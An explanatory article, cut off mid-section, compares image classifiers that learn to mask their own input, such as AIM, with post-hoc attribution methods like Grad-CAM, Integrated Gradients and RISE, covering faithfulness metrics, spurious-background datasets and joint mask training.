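# Image models that learn to mask their own input, and how they compare with post-hoc attribution

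## Background: classifiers, explanations and the two meanings of masking

Self-masking image classifiers are neural networks that hide most of an image, or most of their own internal features, and classify the image from what remains. A selector takes the image and outputs a mask, which is a map of the places that stay visible. A predictor then classifies the image from those places. The network is trained with only ordinary class labels, and a person can inspect the mask afterwards as an explanation of the prediction. The best-known recent example is *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025), short for "Amending Inherent Interpretability via Self-Supervised Masking". The more common way to explain a classifier is post-hoc attribution, which estimates which pixels mattered to a network that has already been trained. Comparing the two approaches requires some vocabulary from computer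 vision, a few definitions of what makes an explanation good, and a handful of test datasets, most of which mainly contain bird images.

### Classifiers, feature maps and tokens

An image classifier receives a grid of pixels, typically 224 by 224 with three colour values each, and outputs a probability for every class on a fixed list. It computes these probabilities through layers of arithmetic with adjustable weights. Training changes the weights to lower the classification loss, which is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The loss has no term for where in the image the evidence lies.

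In a convolutional network, each layer slides small filters, often three by three, across the grid below it. This produces a stack of feature maps, which form a grid where each position holds a list of numbers describing what the filters detected around it. The grids shrink as the network deepens. In ConvNeXt-tiny, one of the networks to which Alshami and colleagues add masks, the four stages produce grids of 56, 28, 14 and 7 positions on a side. The last grid has 49 positions, each corresponding to a block of 32 by 32 pixels.

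A position depends on a region of the input wider than its own block, called its receptive field, because every layer draws on neighbouring positions in the layer below. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain that the field grows linearly with each added layer and multiplicatively with each step that shrinks the grid. Within the field, central pixels reach the output by more paths than outer pixels do, so influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. For n layers of k-by-k filters with equal weights and no shrinking, the field is n(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide and the standard deviation of the influence is √(n(k² − 1)/12). Twenty layers of three-by-three filters give a field 41 pixels wide and a standard deviation of less than 4 pixels.

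Masking one position in a deep feature map does not remove the pixels beneath it from the computation, because neighbouring positions that stay unmasked may already carry information from those pixels.

Vision transformers instead divide the image into small patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) showed that a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, classifies images well when it receives these patches as a sequence. A 224-by-224 image cut into 16-by-16 patches yields 196 of them. The network turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and adds a code for its position. Every token can exchange information with every other from the first layer on, so a token's receptive field covers the whole image almost immediately. But the patches do not overlap, so deleting a token at the input removes exactly the 256 pixels in its patch.

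### A right answer from the wrong evidence

In a photograph of a duck on a lake, both the duck and the lake are cues to the label "waterbird". A classifier that responds only to the lake still labels this photograph correctly. The lake is a spurious feature, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the object.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to measure the problem. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new scenes, placing 95% of the waterbirds over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. They trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, in the ordinary way. Average test accuracy was 97.3%, but worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the hardest of the four combinations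 of bird and background, was 60.0%. The average is high because they weight each combination by its share of the training set, where mismatched birds are rare. The network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so it had presumably memorised those images rather than learned from them what a waterbird looks like.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) studies networks that classify images using named concepts such as wing colour or type of scenery. Retraining these networks on the bird concepts alone raised worst-group performance on Waterbirds by 6 to 13 percentage points.

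Classifiers can also learn to rely on backgrounds in ordinary photographs, where nothing has been pasted in. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted part of ImageNet, the standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, into nine broad classes such as dog, vehicle and fish, and called the result ImageNet-9. Classifiers trained on the backgrounds alone, with the objects removed, still reached about 40 to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. To measure how much a normal classifier depends on the background, they pasted each object onto a background from another image of its own class, then onto one from a random class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two. For a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 76.3%, a gap of 6 points. For a ResNet-50 trained only on the nine classes, the gap was 14.3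 points.

Backgrounds can also help a classifier. Xiao and colleagues found that their classifiers were right on the original photograph but wrong when the object was placed on an unrelated background for roughly 35% of the test images. A network that learns to hide all background loses this help, though it also avoids the risk of being misled by the background.

### Post-hoc attribution and inherent interpretability

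Worst-group accuracy can reveal a spurious feature only after someone has guessed what the feature is and sorted the images by it. An explanation of a single prediction might reveal the feature without anyone having to guess it first.

Post-hoc attribution takes a trained classifier and scores each pixel or region of an image by its estimated importance to a prediction. The scores form a heat map over the image. Grad-CAM, the method most often compared with masks, computes the scores from the network's gradients. RISE computes them by covering the image with random masks and recording how the class probability changes. In an example from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), a ResNet-50 predicted a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Post-hoc attribution doesn't change the classifier, so it doesn't reduce accuracy and can be applied to networks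 already in use. But the map is an estimate made by a separate procedure, and it can be wrong.

A model is inherently interpretable if its explanation is part of the computation that produces its prediction. AIM multiplies its feature maps by a mask of zeros and ones before it classifies, so a position multiplied by zero contributes nothing of its own to the result. Alshami and colleagues describe this as "what you see causes what you get". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that inherent interpretability is a claim that must be verified, and that a built-in explanation has to pass the same tests as a post-hoc one. They cite the example of attention weights in language models, which set how strongly each word draws on the others. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that interpretation.

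### Faithfulness, plausibility and sufficiency

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. An explanation can easily have one without the other. If a classifier recognizes ducks by the lake around them, a heat map covering the lake is faithful, but a person would think it was a mistake and be more convinced by an unfaithful map that outlined the duck.

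Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending together with an explanation that only appears to give the model's reasons. They conclude that human opinion should play no part in testing faithfulness, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation by eye would already understand the model and not need one. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and so fails on some input.

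No one can measure faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls it an open validation problem because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

Sufficiency is the proxy that fits masks most naturally. A region is sufficient if it alone is enough for the model to reach its prediction. Write x for the image, m for a mask with 1 at visible pixels and 0 at hidden ones, and r for the fill value, which is whatever replaces a hidden pixel (zero, grey or noise, for instance). The masked image is then

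m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ r,

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The test of sufficiency is to run the model on this image and check that its probability for the original class stays close to what it was on x. The reverse test, called comprehensiveness, hides the chosen region instead, and the probability ought to drop.

A mask can pass the sufficiency test without showing which part of the image the model relied on. The whole image is always sufficient, so passing is informative only when the active area, the fraction of the mask that is switched on, is small. An image can also contain several sufficient regions. If the duck's head and wing are each sufficient, a mask that shows only the head passes the test even if the model relied on the wing when given the full photograph.

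### Two meanings of masking

The "self-supervised masking" in AIM's title is easy to confuse with masked pretraining, a separate and much larger line of work. The standard example is *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Its method hides a random 75% of an image's patches, 147 out of 196, and a vision transformer encoder processes the remaining 49. A small decoder then predicts the missing pixels from the encoded patches and placeholder tokens for the hidden ones. Training minimizes the squared error on the hidden patches and uses no class labels.

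The proportion is deliberately high because neighbouring patches are so similar that a network could fill in a few gaps by extending nearby lines and textures. By comparison, BERT, the language model that made the technique popular, typically hides only 15% of the words in a text. After pretraining, He and colleagues discard the decoder and apply the encoder to complete images. The masks are random, so they carry no information about which patches matter, and they are no longer used when the network classifies images.

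In AIM and related models, the network computes a mask from the image and classifies through it, both in training and in use. It learns to mask from class labels, and a mask is good if the resulting classification is correct. "Self-supervised" usually means learning without human labels, but here it means only that nobody draws or labels the masks, so "weakly supervised" would arguably be a better description. Whether random masking in pretraining also makes a network easier to interpret is a separate, empirical question.

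### Scoring an explanation

The Energy Pointing Game (EPG) score is the share of an attribution map's total weight that falls inside the object's outline. If a map puts 7 units of attribution on the duck in the photograph and 3 on the lake, the score is 7/10, or 0.7. An older test, the pointing game, checks only whether the map's highest point lands on the object. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) replaced that test with the EPG score.

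A map that spreads its weight evenly gets an EPG score equal to the fraction of the picture that the object fills, so 0.4 is a poor result for a bird that takes up 40% of the frame and a very good one for a distant hockey puck. Wang and colleagues left out images in which the object filled more than half the frame. They also used rectangular boxes, which include some background, whereas Alshami and colleagues use pixel-level outlines of the birds. When Alshami and colleagues report EPG for a masked network, they compute it from a post-hoc map of that network, usually Grad-CAM, and not from the mask. Since people draw the outlines, a map scores higher when it matches a human idea of the object. A map that correctly marks the road as the reason for the answer "car" scores lower, as Petsiuk and colleagues observed about localisation tests in general.

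Their own alternative needs no outline. For the deletion score, a program removes pixels in order of the importance the map assigns them, highest first, and runs the classifier after every step. The score is the area under the curve that plots the probability of the originally predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed. A good map ranks the decisive pixels first, so the curve falls fast and the area is small. Suppose the probability starts at 0.9 and drops to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 when a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the pixels are gone. The area is about 0.21. A worse ranking that gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 at the same points has an area of about 0.54. The insertion score is computed by adding pixels instead, most important first, and a larger area is better.

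Both scores depend on what replaces a missing pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues fill deleted pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion, they start from a heavily blurred copy of the image, because on a blank canvas an oval group of inserted pixels might look to the classifier like a balloon.

### The test datasets

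Most of the bird images come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB-200, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. With about 30 training images per species, it tests whether a network can tell similar birds apart by small details. Outlines of the birds are available, which makes it possible to compute EPG scores and paste in new backgrounds.

Waterbirds groups the species into two classes and has two main versions. Sagawa and colleagues created Waterbirds-95%. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (2022) also uses Waterbirds-100%, in which every training image has a background that matches the bird. A model can therefore fit that training set perfectly by detecting either water or waterbirds, and the labels do not show which cue is the right one. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) uses the same images for two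 opposite tasks, classifying the birds and classifying the backgrounds, and steers the network towards one or the other with boxes drawn on 1% of the training images. Both versions have test sets in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

TravelingBirds keeps all 200 species. For *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues pasted the birds of each species onto images of its own randomly chosen type of place in the training set, then shuffled the pairings for the test set, so a cuckoo shown on forest paths in training appears in coffee shops in the test. A standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test images.

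*Hard ImageNet*, by Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, keeps the images' original backgrounds. It covers 15 ImageNet classes, including ski, snorkel, balance beam and hockey puck, for which the five most influential features in a trained network were all spurious. The researchers collected object outlines for 19,097 training and 750 validation images. The objects tend to be small and off-centre, and *Corner Cases* (2025) also links the size and position of objects in ImageNet to the strength of background cues. When Moayeri and colleagues removed the object, a small vision transformer still chose the original class, out of a thousand, more than half the time.

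## How post-hoc attribution works and where it fails

Post-hoc methods score pixels either by computing gradients inside the trained network or by altering the image and running the network again. A gradient is the rate at which an output, such as the score for "duck", changes when one number in the image or the network changes slightly. Some of these methods search for a mask that hides most of the image while preserving the prediction. This mask can look just like AIM's, even though nobody trained the classifier to work with one.

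### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM combines the feature maps of one convolutional layer into a heat map for a chosen class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to things like object parts and its grid still preserves where those parts are.

The program first runs the image through the network and stores the feature maps A¹, A² and so on, along with yᶜ, the raw score for class c before the network converts scores into probabilities. It then computes the gradient of yᶜ with respect to every position (i, j) of every map, and averages these gradients over the Z positions of each map to get one weight per map:

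αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero (an operation called ReLU):

Lᶜ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ)

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because these probably belong to other classes. Keeping them made the maps worse at locating objects. Finally, the program stretches the small grid to the size of the image.

Suppose the layer has only two 2×2 feature maps, A¹ and A², and the class is "duck". A¹ responds to bills and A² to reeds. The gradients for A¹ average 0.5 and those for A² average −0.25, so the heat map is ReLU(0.5A¹ − 0.25A²).

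| Position | A¹ | Gradient for A¹ | A² | Gradient for A² | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 3 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Top right | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | −0.25 | −1 | 0 |

The bill in the top left correctly gets most of the heat, but the top right wrongly gets some too. The gradients there are 0 and −0.25, so activity at that position slightly lowers the duck score. The error arises because Grad-CAM replaces the gradients at individual positions with their average. It doesn't occur at the last convolutional layer of networks such as ResNet-50, which average each feature map and then apply a single linear layer, because each map's gradient is the same at every position.

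Grad-CAM takes little compute, needing one forward pass and part of a backward pass, but its maps are coarse. In VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the map has 14 by 14 cells, and each cell may carry information from pixels well outside the block of the image it covers.

To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the results with the heat maps. The rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This was higher than for the older methods they tried, but still low. They also made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for the dog and the cat still highlighted the animals. Selvaraju and colleagues count this as robustness, but it also means that a sensible-looking map for a class is no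 evidence that the network gives that class a high probability.

### Integrated Gradients

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and a network's output often levels off once the evidence is strong. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a score based on it is also zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1.

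Integrated Gradients fixes this by averaging gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′, usually an all-black image, to the real image x. The score of pixel i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output for the class. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1.

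In practice, a program fades the image in from black, computes the gradient at each of 20 to 300 steps, and averages the results. The scores should add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, so users can check whether they took enough steps.

The method assumes that the baseline represents an absence of information. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so those pixels get zero attribution however much the network relied on them. A coot, a waterbird with black plumage, would get almost no attribution on its body.

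Sundararajan and colleagues defend their method with axioms rather than experiments because no experiment they could think of separated errors caused by unnatural test images, by the network and by the attribution method. They prove that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path from baseline to image, only the straight line always gives equal scores to inputs that play identical roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy from 2026, points out that such proofs rest on assumptions, since each fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

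Attribution methods can disagree even on very simple functions. For F = min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁. A method based on Shapley values, which averages over every order in which the inputs can be switched on, splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective, and that their method doesn't address how inputs interact.

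### Occlusion and RISE

Occlusion needs no gradients. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered this probability and changed the network's top prediction to "tennis ball".

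Occlusion requires one run of the network for each position of the square, so a 64-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time requires 441 runs on a 224-by-224 image. Occlusion also assumes that the evidence fits under the square and that nothing else in the image can replace it. If the network can recognize a duck from either its head or its wing, covering only one of them doesn't change the output, and the method gives both a score of zero.

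RISE hides many regions at once. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel as the average class probability over random masks that leave the pixel visible:

S(pixel) = E[f(x ⊙ M) | M(pixel) = 1]

Suppose an image consists of a head, a wing and a lake. Each is visible in half of the masks, independently of the others. The network gives "duck" a probability of 0.9 if the head or the wing is visible, and 0.1 otherwise. The head and the wing both score 0.9. The lake scores 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, because the head or the wing is visible in three quarters of the masks that show the lake. RISE therefore works when regions are redundant, where occlusion fails. But a region with no influence can still score 0.7, so only differences between scores are informative.

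To make a mask, Petsiuk and colleagues switch each cell of a 7-by-7 grid on or off at random, enlarge the grid smoothly and shift it by a random distance. They use a grid because masking pixels independently would create far too many possible masks, and because tiny pixel changes can sharply alter a classifier's output. They used 4,000 masks per image for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, so RISE takes thousands of times as much computation as Grad-CAM.

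On ImageNet with ResNet-50, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108, against 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for occlusion (lower is better). Its insertion score was 0.727, against 0.677 for Grad-CAM and 0.662 for occlusion (higher is better). These tests favour RISE somewhat, since they also work by hiding pixels. Some of its maps were noisy, partly because even thousands of masks are a small sample of the possible ones. Like every method that hides pixels, RISE relies on the assumption that the network's outputs on unfamiliar, partly blank images show how it handles normal ones.

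### Learning a mask for a frozen classifier

Instead of averaging random masks, Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for a good mask directly. Write θ for the classifier's weights, f_c for its probability for class c, and ‖m‖₁ for the sum of the mask's values, which lie between 0 and 1. One version of their method looks for the smallest region that preserves the prediction:

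minimise over m: λ‖m‖₁ − f_c(m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ r; θ)

λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. The other version minimises λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c to find the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction. In both, each step runs the classifier on the masked image, computes the gradient with respect to m and adjusts m. The search never updates the classifier's weights θ, so the classifier's output for each image stays the same. Fong and Vedaldi took 300 steps per image and usually blurred the hidden region instead of filling it with a constant.

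The search can find a mask that changes the classifier's answer by exploiting the classifier's quirks. In one case the mask added fine swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another it drew sharp marks in the sky instead of hiding the pole that the network had recognised. To counter this, Fong and Vedaldi learn a low-resolution mask, penalise rough edges and shift the image slightly at random during the search.

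An advantage of such masks is that anyone can test them by editing the image. For a picture of a truck, an earlier gradient-based method highlighted the rear bumper. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box around the bumper, the truck probability rose from 0.717 to 0.850, so the network did not need the bumper to recognize the truck.

Choosing λ is awkward because it trades the size of the mask against the class probability. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) removes λ by fixing the mask's area and finding the mask of that area with the highest class score. It then picks the smallest area that reaches a chosen score. *NeuroMask* (Alzantot, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2019) keeps the trade-off and compares the outputs of two frozen copies of the classifier, one given the full image and the other the masked image. The evidence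 for NeuroMask is mostly a visual comparison of the resulting maps.

A separate search for every image takes hundreds of forward and backward passes, as *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) notes. The alternative is to train a second network, with weights φ, that outputs a mask for any image in one pass. Its training objective has the general form

minimise over φ: Σₓ [ d(f(x; θ), f(x_m; θ)) + λ‖m_φ(x)‖₁ ]

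where x_m is the masked image and d measures how far the classifier's output has moved. Training changes φ and leaves θ alone. Phillips, Goh and Hodas (2019), in *Explanatory Masks for Neural Network Interpretability*, describe this step plainly: they freeze the original network's weights and train only the mask network, in their case to keep the predictions accurate.

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, trained a separate mask network for each of three ImageNet classifiers, using 250,000 images. The masks for AlexNet, the weakest of the three, were slightly larger, possibly because it needs more evidence to classify an image.

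*Finding NEM-U* (Møller, Igel and colleagues, 2024) trains a mask network to explain another network's internal summary of an image rather than a class score. Its Neural Explanation Masks take 0.002 seconds per image, compared with 0.072 for Integrated Gradients and about 2 seconds for a method based on random masks. But the masks also depend on the mask network's training images, so two mask networks can produce different masks for the same classifier and image. The masks were much denser when the mask network was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, than when it was trained on the smaller VOC collection.

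Phillips and colleagues trained a mask for a network that predicts how well chemicals dissolve, and the network's error fell from 0.846 to 0.831 when it received masked inputs. The difference is slight, but it raises a similar worry, because a mask network that improves the predictions is contributing to them as well as explaining them.

For vision transformers, *VISION DIFFMASK* (Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, 2023) replaces the trade-off with a limit. Its mask network keeps as few patches as possible while the predicted probabilities stay within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.1 from the original ones. It fills hidden patches with a learned vector because a black patch still gives a vision transformer information.

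VISION DIFFMASK was tested on a task with a known answer. A transformer learned to count the red cells in a three-by-three grid of coloured cells, and either the red cells alone or all the other cells alone are enough to work out the count. In every published example, VISION DIFFMASK marked one of these two sets, while Grad-CAM and two methods designed for transformers sometimes marked neither.

The results on photographs were mixed. One test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, removed the patches ranked least important first and measured the area under the accuracy curve. Higher is better on this test, and VISION DIFFMASK scored 21.8 to Grad-CAM's 14.7. A second test removed the most important patches first, so lower is better. VISION DIFFMASK scored 12.9, Grad-CAM 12.6 and the best rival 9.8. VISION DIFFMASK's masks are almost all-or-nothing, so they hardly rank the patches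 within the object.

Like the heat maps, all these masks leave the classifier unchanged. If it relies on the lake behind a duck, a mask may reveal this but won't correct it.

### Maps that ignore the network, and cues that maps miss

A faithful map should change when the network changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by randomizing the weights of a trained ImageNet network, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputing the maps after each step. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation, which sharpens gradient maps by discarding negative signals during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed even when the upper layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed.

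In another test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise their training images. Maps from Integrated Gradients still showed a recognisable digit, largely because the method multiplies by the input. A person could easily mistake this for evidence that the network had found the digit's shape. Some of the maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

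Selvaraju and colleagues had asked 43 online workers which of two objects in an image a map was explaining. The workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with Guided Backpropagation. So a map can help people name an object even if it is largely insensitive to what the network has learned. Passing the randomisation test doesn't prove a map faithful either, because the test shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way.

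In practice, it matters more whether maps expose spurious features that nobody suspected. Selvaraju and colleagues describe a case where they did. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses using 250 image-search results for each, and its accuracy was only 82% on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM maps showed that the model was using faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy rose to 90%.

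This is one case, and gender is a bias people already know to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a more controlled study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted artificial cues in medical and dog images, trained networks that verifiably relied on them, and checked whether explanations would reveal this to someone who didn't know the cue. The methods they tried were ineffective, especially for cues with no visible shape, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also highlighted planted cues in networks that did not rely on them. Both errors matter for the duck on the lake, since a lake is spread across the picture and a map may mark it whether or not the network uses it.

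### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some of these failures are unavoidable for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the image and on the baseline. It is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of its scores for each model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the set of possible models includes functions that bend many times, which is true of neural networks.

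Someone with only the scores then wants to know how the model behaves near the input, for instance whether increasing a feature slightly would raise the output. According to the theorem, no rule for answering this from the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing. For any such rule, the rate of correct "yes" answers and the rate of correct "no" answers add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which is the sum a coin flip achieves.

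An example with one feature shows why. Suppose two models each have a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 0.6. The second's rises from 0 to 0.9 as the feature reaches 1.5, then falls to 0.6 at 2. Completeness requires a score of 0.6 in both cases, but increasing the feature near 2 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It applies only to methods that are both complete and linear. Grad-CAM is neither, because its scores don't add up to any particular quantity and it sets negative values to zero. RISE is linear but not complete. The theorem also describes the worst case, and the outputs of trained networks may vary less sharply than it allows. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and answering it by running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs.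 A learned mask fits this advice fairly well when the question is whether the visible pixels are enough for the prediction, because anyone can test that by running the classifier on the masked image.

### How training changes the maps

Defenders of post-hoc attribution reasonably argue that it has the practical advantage of explaining the model actually in use. CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, worked only on networks with a particular final layer. Selvaraju and colleagues report that converting VGG-16 to this form raised its ImageNet error from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM needs no conversion, so the error stays at 30.4%.

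The quality of attribution maps depends on how the model was trained, even when its predictions stay the same. *How to Probe* (Gairola, Böhle and colleagues, 2025) traces this to cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which depends only on the differences between class scores. Scores of 2 for "duck" and 1 for "goose" give the same probabilities, 73% and 27%, as scores of 7 and 6, so training doesn't favor either pair. But attribution methods that start from the raw scores can produce different maps for the two.

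Gairola and colleagues built two final layers that give identical predictions for every image. They explained both with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. To test the explanations, they arranged images of different classes in a grid and measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the image of the right class. The share was 65.7% with one final layer and 11.9% with the other.

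Their remedy is to train the final layer with binary cross-entropy, which treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question and so penalises high scores for the wrong classes. They took ResNet-50 networks that others had pretrained in various ways, froze everything except the final layer, and trained that layer with each loss. The grid scores for LRP rose sharply:

| Pretraining method | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
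|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52% | 92% |
| MoCov2 | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |

DINO, MoCov2 and BYOL learn from images without labels, and CLIP learns from images paired with text. The change had little effect on accuracy, which moved by between −1.2 and +0.4 percentage points for three vision transformers. Integrated Gradients also improved, but Grad-CAM, the method that people most often compare with masks, did not improve consistently on ordinary networks.

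The grid test measures location rather than faithfulness. Gairola and colleagues also ran a deletion test, which gives better evidence of faithfulness, and found that predictions were more stable when they removed the least important pixels first. Their remedy weakens the practical argument for post-hoc methods a little, because replacing the final layer of a model already in use means explaining a slightly different model.

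Built-in explanations depend on training in the same way. Gairola and colleagues repeated the experiment on B-cos networks, which are designed to compute their output for each image as a weighted sum of its pixels. The weights serve as the explanation. With DINO pretraining, changing the loss used to train the final layer raised the grid score from 43% to 80%.

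## How a model learns a mask without mask labels

A mask network for a frozen classifier can only select regions that the classifier already responds to. In joint training, the classifier learns alongside the mask network, so it can adapt to images that are mostly hidden. The class labels are still the only guide to which regions should stay visible.

### The joint objective

The selector, with weights φ, outputs a probability for each place in the image x, and the program uses these probabilities to draw a mask m. The predictor, with weights θ, receives the masked image x_m and outputs a probability for the correct label y. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the shared objective of such models as

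maximise over φ and θ: E[ log p_θ(y | x_m) − λR(m) ]

where E is the average over training images and over the masks drawn for them, R(m) grows with the size of the mask, and λ is again the weight on size.

Suppose the selector can show either five cells covering the duck's head or fifteen covering the whole bird. The predictor gives "duck" a probability of 0.90 from the head and 0.95 from the whole bird, and R is the number of open cells. With λ = 0.01, the head scores log 0.90 − 0.05 = −0.155 and the whole bird scores log 0.95 − 0.15 = −0.201, so training favours the head. With λ = 0.001, the scores are −0.110 and −0.066, and training favours the whole bird.

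Each training step updates both networks. The selector shifts towards masks that work well with the current predictor, and the predictor gets better at classifying from the masks it receives. This mutual adaptation also makes label encoding possible, because the predictor can learn to identify the class from the shape of the mask.

### L2X and INVASE

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song et al., 2018) derives this objective from information theory. Its method, L2X, looks for the k input features with the highest mutual information with the output, meaning the features that most reduce uncertainty about the output when known. Apart from a constant, this mutual information equals the average of log P(y | x_S), where x_S is the chosen part of the input.

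P(y | x_S) is unknown, and it can't be estimated separately for each selection of cells because there are about 92 billion ways to choose 12 cells out of 49. Chen and colleagues therefore train a single predictor to approximate it for every selection, with zeros in place of the hidden features. The predictor's average log-probability can't exceed the true value, so training the predictor brings the estimate closer to that value, while the selector is trained to pick better features.

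L2X evaluates features as a set. In one synthetic test, the label depends on the product of two of the ten features, so neither helps predict it without the other. Methods that score each feature separately can do poorly in such cases.

Although L2X trains its two networks together, it began as a post-hoc method. Its training targets are the outputs of an existing model rather than the true labels. If that model classifies a goose as a duck, L2X learns to find the pixels that support "duck".

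L2X also picks the same number of features for every input, even though a distant duck fills fewer cells than a close one. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) removes this restriction. Its selector makes an independent yes-or-no decision for each feature, and a penalty on the number of selected features keeps the selection small. A third network, the baseline, helps train the selector.

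*Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2022) showed that L2X and INVASE are special cases of one statistical model that differ in how they draw masks and limit mask size. It classes both as ways of training a substitute for an existing model. A self-explaining classifier instead learns from the true labels from the start. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola's 2016 system did this for text by selecting words from a document, and AIM does it for images.

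### Why a yes-or-no mask blocks the gradient

Networks learn by following gradients, and a yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient. Suppose a cell is visible whenever the selector gives it a score above zero. Raising the score from 0.4 to 0.5 leaves the cell visible, so the loss doesn't change and the gradient is zero. At a score of exactly zero, the mask jumps from 0 to 1 and has no gradient. Either way, the selector gets no information about how to change its scores.

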